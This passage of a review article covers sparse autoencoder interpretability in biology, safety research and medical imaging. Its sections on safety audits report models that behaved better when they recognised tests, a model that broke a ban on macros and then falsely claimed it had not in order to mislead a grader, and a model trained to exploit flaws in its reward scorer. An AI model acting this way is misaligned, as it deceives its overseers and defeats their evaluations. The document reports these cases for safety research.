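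Kendiukhov tested 100 genes, including 48 transcription factors. Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92% of cases, but the changed features matched the known targets of only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6%. He had set a goal of at least 30%.

Kendiukhov had trained the autoencoders only on K562 cells, so they might have missed features that matter in other tissues. He then trained new ones on a mixture of K562, immune, kidney and lung cells. The best of the four layers he tried gave 5 matches out of 48. None of these five transcription factors was among the three that matched originally, so the increase looks more like chance than a small improvement.

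Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not in the autoencoder. The result fits that explanation, and his earlier study of the models' attention weights also found signs of which genes are active together but little sign of which genes control others. But the new experiment changed only the cells used to train the autoencoder, and a different autoencoder design or a linear probe might have found more. The test was also limited, because each experiment used 20 cells and changed an average of 2.5 features, and the database of known targets is incomplete. A positive control, such as a model known to have learned which genes control others, would make the result more convincing.

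The features affect Geneformer's predictions. Kendiukhov removed 50 well-annotated features one at a time and measured the change in the model's output. The typical effect was 2.36 times as large for genes that matched the feature's annotation as for other genes. The same test on scGPT found no such difference, with a ratio of 0.98. The scGPT result is hard to interpret because he had not kept the genes' real activity levels and gave every gene the same value.

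### Tracing connections between features

Kendiukhov (2026) followed up with *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, which studied how features affect one another. He removed a feature in one layer and measured the change in every feature in later layers, across 200 cells. He recorded a connection if the average change was more than half its standard deviation and went in the same direction in over 70% of cells. He found 96,892 connections in four set-ups across the two models. For example, removing a feature for DNA damage weakened later features for DNA copying and cell division, which fits how cells pause division to repair their DNA.

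In Kendiukhov's main Geneformer set-up, 52.4% of connections between annotated features joined two with a shared database term, compared with 8.5% when he shuffled the annotations. But he had chosen the starting features because they were well annotated. With randomly chosen ones, the share fell to between 21.5% and 26.3%, still about three times the chance level. He recommends that other researchers also report this kind of check.

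He then tested whether the connections predicted what happens in real cells. If removing one feature weakens another, turning down the first feature's genes might also lower the activity of the second feature's genes. In K562 cells, the predicted direction was right 52.08% of the time. This sounds slightly better than guessing, but most predictions and most measured changes were decreases, so they would often agree by accident. If 85% of predictions and 53% of measurements are decreases, the expected agreement is:

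0.85 × 0.53 + 0.15 × 0.47 ≈ 0.521

Chance agreement in Kendiukhov's test was 52.06%, so the connections predicted almost nothing about the direction of change when a gene was turned down. In a second cell line, agreement was 56.40%, against 56.05% by chance. The connections were still a highly reproducible property of the model, since the strengths of those found with both 50 and 200 cells correlated at 0.97.

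Kendiukhov does see a weak sign of real control. The pairs of factor and target suggested by the connections appeared about twice as often as expected in laboratory maps of where transcription factors attach to DNA. In K562 cells, agreement on direction was 0.89 percentage points above chance for pairs found in the maps and 0.03 points above chance for other pairs, which he describes as a roughly 30-fold difference. But with only 3,545 mapped pairs, chance alone would typically shift the agreement by about 0.8 points, so the overlap with the maps is better evidence than the 30-fold difference.

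Both models learned from experimentally unaltered cells, where it is hard to tell whether one gene controls another or the two are just active together. Kendiukhov suggests training future models to predict what changes when experiments switch genes off.

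## Safety researchers lower their expectations, March 2025 to 2026

While biologists were taking up sparse autoencoders, some of the safety researchers who had done most to develop them were losing confidence in the method. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on it and had released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the team could not check directly whether its autoencoders had found them, and it decided to test them on a practical task instead. The team reasoned that if the method was ever going to reveal something as subtle as a deceptive goal, it should already do something useful that simpler methods couldn't.

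### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the DeepMind team published their results in March 2025. The task was to decide from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B whether a user was asking for help with something harmful. A request counted as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

The researchers trained their classifiers on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful requests included extra wording meant to get past a chatbot's refusals. Some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The test set used different disguises from the training set, so a classifier that had only learned to recognise the ones in training would fail.

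The team expected features to do well on these unfamiliar requests. A linear probe weighs every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few features is less able to do this, if the features match concepts the model uses.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single feature could fit even the training data. Combinations of about 20 features fitted it and also handled new requests of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones.

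One possible cause was that Gemma Scope's autoencoders were trained on general text rather than conversations. The team trained them further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. Training new autoencoders on chat data alone worked about as well.

Another experiment showed that the autoencoders were losing relevant information. The team trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations, without limiting how many features could contribute. On familiar requests, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar requests, they scored 0.048 lower with the original autoencoder and 0.039 lower with one trained further on chat data. Using too few features therefore does not fully explain the poor results.

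Smith and colleagues could not say how much of the problem was fixable. "Harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have performed poorly. Or the dictionaries might have missed or blurred the relevant concepts, which better training could correct. The team suspected a mixture of causes but wrote that "it's hard to draw a clear conclusion from the data available".

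The features did help the team find flaws in its data. In an early version of the dataset, a feature for question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the results slightly understate what the features contributed.

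The team decided to lower the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It described its own probing results as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and also relied on negative results from other projects. But it wrote that "we are not committing to giving up on SAEs", and still expected them to help explore mysterious failures in models.

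### A hundred more classification tasks

One of those other projects, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), was much broader. It collected 113 classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Two of the researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not fully independent.

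The group tested whether feature-based probes would help someone who wants the best classifier for a task. For each task, it trained five standard kinds of classifier on Gemma's activations, picked the one that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. It then repeated the process with feature-based probes among the options. With plenty of training data, a feature-based probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

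The researchers next tried conditions that should have favoured features. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, flipped up to half of the labels or changed the kind of text in the test set. Features gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. Validation data would have been misleading when the labels were flipped or the text changed, so in those two conditions the group compared a feature-based probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe.

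A reasonable name for a feature can still mislead. A feature for mentions of living rooms identified the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the text into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had responded in several languages, so researchers can't assume that a feature works in only one language or across languages.

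Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why Anthropic had reported in 2024 that features had a slight advantage on a task about misuse of biology. Anthropic had used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni's group had mostly used only the last token. When the group copied Anthropic's approach, features won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But this gave the features information from the whole text, which the competing probes lacked. After the group added a probe that could also draw on every token, the share fell to 8.7%.

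As in the DeepMind study, features were good at exposing bad data. One feature responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled correct in a standard grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about a quarter of the dataset's labels were wrong. On those sentences, the feature was more accurate than the trained probes, probably because it was not trained on the wrong labels. Logistic regression could also reveal that many labels were wrong.

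In a post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels wrote that finding such problems was considerably easier with features, because researchers could already look up feature descriptions on websites. A linear probe might also miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important. They said they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that early results had repeatedly looked promising until they built a stronger baseline. They compared eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no significant improvement in probing.

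These tests are limited because, according to the paper, even a dictionary of a model's true concepts might give only a small advantage in classification. They also do not show how useful features are when nobody has labels or knows what to look for.

### Steering against simpler methods

Templeton and colleagues had shown that a feature could make Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as a bridge, but they did not compare this with simply asking the model to do so. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting, fine-tuning and several other methods on the Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from published descriptions of Gemma Scope features. A language model then rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read as fluent English (f). The overall score was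 the harmonic mean:

score = 3/(1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A zero on any rating made the overall score zero, so a method got no credit for mentioning the concept in gibberish. The benchmark also measured how well each method detected the concepts in text.

| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Written instructions | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning a small addition to the weights | – | 0.615 |
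| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature | Chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Classifier trained on labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |

For detection, the main problem was the features' descriptions. Choosing a feature with labelled examples instead of by its description raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, though a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. Linear probes steered even worse than features did, so a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer well. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the features' poor results to their automatically written descriptions,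 which often focus on single words and miss broader ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this weakness in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where people tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each of 11 forums, they looked for features whose activity matched a tag that appeared on at least 50 posts. They removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

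With tags from several forums, the steering scores were about as high as LoRA's in the original benchmark, which supports the complaint about bad names. Removing the check on a feature's likely effect made only a modest difference, so features that matched a tag well usually steered well too. Kulkarni and colleagues had found a much weaker link between matching and steering in CLIP, though they measured both differently.

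However, the comparison with LoRA is uneven, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts and the features on common topics that were probably easier. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics than on the original concepts, and it still beat the features. The two studies also differ in what they test. *AxBench* measures whether someone can steer towards a given concept, while the reply shows that some features steer well if researchers are free to choose them. The reply's method also relies on people's labels, though only after the autoencoder has been trained.

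Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for everyday control of a chatbot. They see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm that a feature's name is right.

### DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained a wider change in strategy. The team had given up trying to work out everything a network does and would concentrate on safety problems where it could measure progress. It would use complicated methods only if simple ones failed.

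Sparse autoencoders were the team's main example of how research can go wrong. In 2024 the team had judged them largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. But nobody knew how much error was acceptable, so the team could not tell from a better score whether an autoencoder had become more useful. The team now thought it had learned far more from tests such as the one on harmful requests.

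The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery". Researchers had used them, for example, to find a model's hidden goal and to discover that a model can detect whether it has facts about a particular person or place. But the team recommended building a dataset to study questions that researchers can already state. It had moved away from sparse autoencoders because they did not seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

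Its leading example was Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, according to Google DeepMind.

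Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher and co-author of *AxBench*, thinks that both the rise and the fall of enthusiasm were irrational. In 2026 he said that people had treated sparse autoencoders as the whole of interpretability from roughly 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. In his account, this period began with the Golden Gate demonstration, before the method had a record of success. He says that most negative evaluations carried little weight until influential insiders criticised the method, and that opinion then became too negative. Potts works on competing methods, so he is not a neutral observer. But DeepMind's team cited *AxBench* among its reasons for lowering its expectations in March 2025, so outside criticism did have some influence.

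### Features in safety audits

Safety researchers only partly retreated from sparse autoencoders. In the same month as its post on strategy, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. Anthropic used features to examine its own models before releasing them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. Anthropic used contrasting examples to find features for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested. It then monitored these features on a fraction of transcripts from the later stages of training and used Claude to select cases to investigate.

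In one investigation, the model ran a program rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, then told the user that the program had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers asked whether the model meant to deceive. They traced how earlier features had influenced the answer and found that the model had already worked out 491 when it processed the question, and that this result outweighed the program's output. Features for deception became active after the model gave the answer, which suggests that it registered the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone. The active features alone could easily have given the wrong impression.

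Anthropic also compared features at different stages of the model's training. Features related to factual accuracy became more active in situations that test honesty, and the researchers saw no particularly worrying changes. A similar comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had revealed a sharp rise in awareness of being tested. Features helped researchers find that problem and a simpler direction helped them suppress it, which fits DeepMind's view of what each method is good for.

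The system card also uses features to assess the model's welfare. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes went back and forth between two answers to a problem and wrote as if it were distressed. A feature for panic and anxiety was active in such cases, and in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes overall. This shows that the model represented those emotions, but not that it felt them.

These audits are better evidence that researchers find features useful than that features work better than other methods. Anthropic chose which cases to report and seldom tested whether a simpler method would have led to the same discovery. It used features again in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview.

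Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behaviour but described two practical problems. Features are active at every token, so even a short conversation can produce thousands of readings. Many of these readings concern grammar or particular words, which rarely matter for safety.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained an autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole turn, meaning everything the user or the model writes before the other replies. If 50 features are active per token, a 500-token reply normally gives 25,000 readings, and averaging would reduce this to 50.

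The researchers tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. In one example, the model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the averaged features the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten using features, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones. Averaging makes the general character of a turn easier to see but loses detail. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

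### Natural language autoencoders

A more direct rival appeared in May 2026, when Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced the list of features with ordinary text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error. Like a sparse autoencoder, the system needs no labels for the concepts it finds, but people can read its output without first working out what each feature means.

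The reconstruction error doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude and then penalised large departures from that style. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely affected the reconstruction, so the information seems to be in the meaning rather than in a private code. The trained systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

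The researchers compared the two methods in an audit with a known answer. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, such as supposedly giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly. With a natural language autoencoder, the agent could find the cause without access to the model's training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any set-up. They revealed features for particular quirks, including chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of exploiting a flawed scoring system.

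The natural language autoencoder had an advantage here because it started as a copy of the altered model and so already contained what that model had learned. The sparse autoencoder was trained only on activations from general text. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the altered model's own training data. The natural language autoencoder's results also depended on the layer it was trained on, and a version trained on a later layer produced no mention of the scoring system.

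Both methods contributed to the audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the written descriptions indicated that the model took the user to be a Russian speaker well before it began to answer in Russian, and a feature for Russia became active equally early. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In the Mythos Preview audit, the model used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, although its instructions forbade them, and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The descriptions suggested that it was trying to mislead a grader.

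The descriptions also often contain invented details, such as a historical source that the text never mentions, although the general theme is usually right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for claims that recur across several tokens and check them with other methods, including sparse autoencoder features. The system generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token during a large model's training would take too much computation. A sparse autoencoder needs only a simple calculation for each activation, so it may remain more practical for monitoring at that scale.

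## Medical imaging and clinical AI, where features serve as explanations

Biologists mostly use features as clues to follow up in the laboratory. Medical AI groups also want to show features to doctors or regulators as the reasons for a model's output. For that use, a feature's label must be correct for the patient in question, and the feature must have influenced the output, not merely been active at the same time. Even a correct explanation is of little use if it doesn't help doctors make better decisions.

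### Heatmaps, chosen concepts and learned features

The usual explanation for a medical image model's output is a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions that most influenced it. *From black-box prediction to transparent insight*, a review of explainable AI in liver cancer research, describes a gap between these heatmaps and the concepts radiologists use for diagnosis. A heatmap that highlights a liver tumour shows that the model used that area, but not whether it responded to the tumour's edge or its brightness.

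The review suggests concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have defined, then use those predictions both to make the decision and to explain it. For liver scans, one concept could be washout, where a tumour that took up contrast dye later looks darker than the liver around it. But someone has to choose the concepts and label training images for them, and the explanations can include only those concepts.

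A sparse autoencoder needs no such list and works on an existing model, but researchers must then name its features and establish how they influence the model's decision.

### Features of ordinary anatomy

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. They trained Matryoshka autoencoders on embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to whole images. Two models supplied the embeddings: BiomedParse, a biomedical model, and DINOv3, the general-purpose image model that Beattie and colleagues used for fish and butterflies. For each model, they tried 32 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity. As a random control, they repeated the analysis on BiomedParse with untrained weights.

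| | BiomedParse | DINOv3 | Untrained BiomedParse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 89–94% | 65–84% | 59–92% |
| AUROC for anatomy, original embeddings | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
| AUROC for anatomy, features | 0.82 (best) | 0.85 (best) | 0.61–0.65 |
| Monosemanticity | 0.04–0.39 | 0.36–0.71 | 0.04–0.20 |
| Correct name chosen from five | 70% | 83% | Not tested |

Some autoencoders rebuilt the embeddings of the untrained control model about as well as others rebuilt the trained model's, yet features from the untrained model revealed little about anatomy. High explained variance therefore doesn't show whether the features are meaningful.

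The monosemanticity result is less clear. Wesp and colleagues multiply two numbers, M = C × S. C is the average overlap between the organs shown in any two of a feature's top ten images, and S is higher when those images show fewer organs:

S = 1 − H/ln 121

H is the entropy of how often each organ appears, and 121 is the number of organ labels. If all ten images show the same single organ, M is 1. If they all show the same ten organs, C is still 1, but S is 1 − ln 10/ln 121, or about 0.52. The group says the untrained model scored well below both trained ones, but its range overlaps with BiomedParse's and is clearly separate only from DINOv3's.

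The study's abstract reports that ten features recover up to 87.8% of the original performance, measured as a share of AUROC. Random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is 55% of BiomedParse's score. Counting only the AUROC above 0.5, ten features keep about 73% of BiomedParse's performance and 61% of DINOv3's.

The group also used each image's five strongest features to search for similar images. For BiomedParse, the retrieved images had an average cosine similarity of 0.954 to the original, compared with 0.976 when the search used whole embeddings. For DINOv3, the figures were 0.831 and 0.895. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how similar randomly chosen images are, especially as searching with a single BiomedParse feature already gave 0.93. The search may also have returned slices from the same scan, since scans average nearly 500 slices and the paper does not mention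 excluding them.

The group named features by giving images and patient details to MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model. In a second run, MedGemma was given the same images and selected a description from five options, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly. This tests whether a description fits the images it came from, but not whether it predicts the feature's response to new images, which the describe-and-predict test would measure. The group also left the untrained model out of the five-option test, so it is unknown how many of that model's features MedGemma could have named.

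No clinician judged the features, and the scans show only normal anatomy. So far the results support using features to search a collection of scans, but not to explain a diagnosis.

### Writing and explaining X-ray reports

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry et al., October 2024) was the first attempt to use features for a clinical task. It introduced SAE-Rad, which writes reports on chest X-rays. Hugo Fry, a joint first author, had worked on vision transformers. The group also posted a short version of the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

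SAE-Rad is a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features, trained on the summary vectors of a radiology image model. For each feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the radiologists' reports on the X-rays that activated the feature most and wrote a description of it. For a new X-ray, the system collects the descriptions of all active features, and Claude turns them into a report. The table gives two F1 scores as percentages. One measures how well individual statements agree with the radiologist's report, and the other covers 14 standard findings.

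| System | Statements | 14 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the report of the most similar X-ray | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| MAIRA-2 | 50.4 | 41.6 |

Abdulaal and colleagues emphasise that SAE-Rad beat CheXagent, an existing report-writing model, by 52% on the 14 findings. But copying the report of the most similar X-ray also beat CheXagent on that score. On individual statements, SAE-Rad and CheXagent scored about the same, and Microsoft's MAIRA-2 scored far higher than both. A specialist radiologist also reviewed 30 reports from SAE-Rad, CheXagent and the copying method, but did not assess the features. SAE-Rad's reports needed 7% fewer edits and had almost half the rate of clinically significant errors.

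SAE-Rad is designed so that features shape the report, and the group calls the system "verifiably faithful" to the image model. That depends on the feature descriptions being right, and they come from reports, not from the images. For example, doctors use chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, so a feature that responds to the drain could easily get a description of the collapse. The group tested two features, for pacemakers and enlarged hearts, by changing them and generating new X-rays, and the images changed as expected. In one version, Claude also received the patient's earlier reports, which raised the statement score from 35.2 to 38.5, but a sentence copied from those reports would not come from a feature.

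Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) tried to explain MAIRA-2 itself in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. They trained 16,384 features on its middle layer and had GPT-4o describe them from text alone, because they doubted GPT-4o could read X-rays reliably. In the describe-and-predict test, only 1.8% of the features had an F1 score above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, which they treat as chance.

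An F1 score of 0.5 is easy to reach. Half of the test examples were active, so answering "active" every time gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. Bouzid and colleagues note that the descriptions tended to be too general, which is the fault that lowers the F1 score least. The 1.8% figure therefore better indicates how many features they could explain. Few studies publish scores for nearly every feature, so other dictionaries may be no better.

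Steering worked poorly even for the features with good descriptions. The group increased each feature's activation while MAIRA-2 wrote reports on 7,906 X-ray studies, and a language model judged the changes. The best feature changed its intended subject and nothing else in 11.3% of reports, and about 35% of all reports were unchanged. Increasing a feature for telephoning a doctor with urgent findings added a collapsed lung to one report. That feature may be tied to emergencies in general. If so, its name would mislead a doctor who relied on it.

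In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) applied the method to another chest X-ray model, MedCLIP, and used MedGemma to name the features. They found that the features were more monosemantic than MedCLIP's own units.

### What pathologists recognise in the features

Pathologists, who examine cells and tissue under a microscope, have judged features more directly than radiologists have. An early study was *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings* (2024), by Le, Shen and colleagues at the company PathAI, who called it a preliminary investigation.

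In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on patches from 41,906 pictures of single blood cells. A specialist with about 15 years of experience reviewed 50 features and confirmed that the autoencoder had captured relevant aspects of cell shape, though the paper does not report how many of the 50 passed the review.

In a second review, experts examined the 100 features that differed most between two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia, 50 for each. They recognised 32 of the first 50 and 10 of the second 50 as specific to their subtype. The other 58 might be signs that experts don't yet know, or they might reflect differences in how laboratories stained and photographed the samples.

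Dasdelen and colleagues also counted how often each feature was active in a patient's cells and used only these counts to tell four leukaemia subtypes and healthy donors apart. The F1 score was 0.83, similar to that of an existing deep network. This classifier's output depends entirely on the features, so it resembles a concept bottleneck model whose concepts came from the data.

In a blinded test of *Histoscope*, a tool for inspecting features of bowel tissue, two pathologists judged 82% of the image sets monosemantic. The tool had labelled features by how closely they matched a single diagnosis. The pathologists agreed with all 50 that it called monosemantic, but they also found a single clear pattern in 32 of the 38 that it called polysemantic. They disagreed with the tool mostly because one tissue pattern can occur in several diagnoses. Measures based on diagnostic labels can therefore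 underrate good features, but people who see only a feature's top images tend to overrate it, as the Arabic-script example showed.

*Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes PICASSO, a system containing 40,960 features of the pathology model Virchow2, trained on over 120 million patches of tissue from 32 types of cancer. A companion image generator turns an edited embedding back into a picture. When the researchers raised the feature for lymphocytes, a kind of immune cell, two pathologists could see more of them appear in the picture. The pathologists confirmed that the features matched recognisable tissue patterns, although they did so as collaborators and not in a blinded test.

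Expert review is slow and partly subjective. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) proposes an alternative that needs no human labels, testing whether a model has a feature that tracks cell identity. This test is closer than expert review to the Swiss-Prot checks on protein models.

### Whether the feature drives the decision

A doctor who recognises a feature still doesn't know whether the model used it. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) tested whether features affected the output of Mammo-CLIP, a model that looks for masses and suspicious calcium deposits in mammograms. For each finding, the study ranked 16,384 features by their average strength in images with the finding and in images without it. Keeping only about ten top features nearly preserved the model's AUROC in several cases. Switching off more than ten of the top features lowered it sharply,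 so as a group they did drive the output.

It is less clear what each feature contributed. Ranking by average strength favours features that are active in every image, and one of the top features responded to the background whether or not there were calcium deposits. Nakka sees this as evidence that the model partly relies on irrelevant background. But he switched features off in groups, so this feature may have no effect of its own.

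He also compared the features with regions already marked in the dataset, but did not report asking clinicians about the features. He concluded from the heatmaps that features for calcium deposits matched the marked regions well and those for masses only weakly. But in the fine-tuned model, the top ten features had a higher mean average precision for masses (0.17) than for calcium deposits (0.11).

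Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. They ranked the features by their contribution to each prediction and removed the most important ones first. Removing the top five of each image's 30 active features changed the prediction from tumour to normal in over 80% of 1,000 images. The top feature corresponded to large tumour cells with enlarged nuclei, which a pathologist would also look for.

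Their most practical experiment concerned tissue folds, a common fault in slides. They trained a classifier on data in which folds appeared with normal tissue, then tested it on data in which folds appeared with tumours. The share of tumours it detected fell from 99% to 61%. When they suppressed features for folds, the share rose to 95% without retraining. However, the researchers had created the classifier's flaw themselves and knew what to look for. They also report only the share of tumours detected, so the repair may have caused more false alarms. A single direction computed from slides with and without folds might have worked as well, as simpler directions often did in tests on language models.

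PICASSO also examined a model that predicts mutations in EGFR, a gene that affects the choice of drugs for lung cancer. Two of the most influential features showed hobnailing, where tumour cells bulge into the spaces inside a gland. Their correlations with EGFR mutations across 530 patients were 0.19 and 0.33, so each accounts for at most 11% of the variation. Ninomiya and colleagues had reported a link between hobnail cells and EGFR mutations in the journal *Lung Cancer* in 2009, although Kim and colleagues call hobnailing a previously unrecognised biomarker. The earlier finding supports the feature, and PICASSO seems to have rediscovered a known sign, as the butterfly study did.

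The group also simulated a cancer treatment by raising lymphocyte features in slides from 76 patients, and a survival model predicted lower risk. This tests what the survival model has learned about lymphocytes, not whether the treatment works. The reported p-value of 4 × 10⁻³¹ doesn't match the reported test statistic, which gives about 0.0005 for two groups of 76. *SCALE* (2026) uses 12,288 features as candidate concepts for similar "what if" explanations of whole slides.

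### Language models and patient records

There is less evidence on clinical text. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue for the method in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (*JMIR AI*) but report no experiments. In their main example, a language model suggests acute heart failure, and the active features include ones for fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. A doctor could use such features to check whether the model had picked up the relevant facts or missed a drug allergy.

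They describe sparse autoencoders as tools for auditing a model after the fact, which cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. They also expect doctors to disagree about what to call a feature. One doctor might label a feature for chest pain and certain heart tests "myocardial infarction", while another might label it "unstable angina". The group recommends keeping every reviewer's label and reporting how often reviewers agree.

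Metzger and colleagues also warn about cost, estimating $1,000 to $4,000 to train one autoencoder on a large language model. Training one on image embeddings can be much cheaper; PICASSO's took about 14 hours on a single graphics processor.

Two other studies use features to examine medical models directly. *PSF-Med* (2026) investigates why MedGemma's answers about medical images sometimes flip when someone rewords the question. It uses a dictionary from the public Gemma Scope 2 collection instead of training a new one. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* examines a model that predicts patients' outcomes from hospital records. The model's features grouped clinical events differently from the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnoses. A language model interpreted those features, so the difference may partly reflect how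 it described them.

### Explanations for doctors and regulators

The studies of scans, X-rays, mammograms, blood cells and tumour slides did not test whether doctors make better decisions when they can see the features. Research on other kinds of explanation suggests the effect could go either way. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on the individual image's features than with ones based on typical cases. It also cites evidence that clinicians may express doubts about an AI system's advice and follow it anyway.

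*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) studied clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Their confidence rose when they could check the system's evidence, but their trust collapsed when its weights were illogical. They learned from a disagreement with the system only if its reasons were medically plausible, and otherwise dismissed new insights as errors. This is a problem for sparse autoencoders because doctors may accept a feature just because its automatic name sounds right, and reject one that represents a new finding.

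Arul Selvam and Tamije Selvy (2026), in *Bridging trust and performance in intelligent systems*, argue that methods like sparse autoencoders are hard to communicate to clinicians and regulators, though they did not test this. The law may not require explanations that detailed. Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That right covers emergency triage of patients but not most AI medical devices, which count as high-risk under a separate rule. The US Food and Drug Administration, with Canadian and British regulators, published principles in 2024 that call for clear information about a device's use and performance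 and, when available, its logic.

A list of active features would not meet the Article 86 standard by itself, because it doesn't show which features mattered to the decision. Removing features one at a time, as in PICASSO, could identify the main ones. The feature names would also need a known error rate, which the automatic names in most of these studies lack. The developer would also have to check that the decision stays the same when the model uses the embedding rebuilt by the autoencoder. PICASSO's rebuilt embeddings barely changed predictions on average, but a patient is entitled to an explanation of their own case, and the part the autoencoder failed to rebuild might have been decisive in that case.

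## Recommender systems and the compression of embeddings

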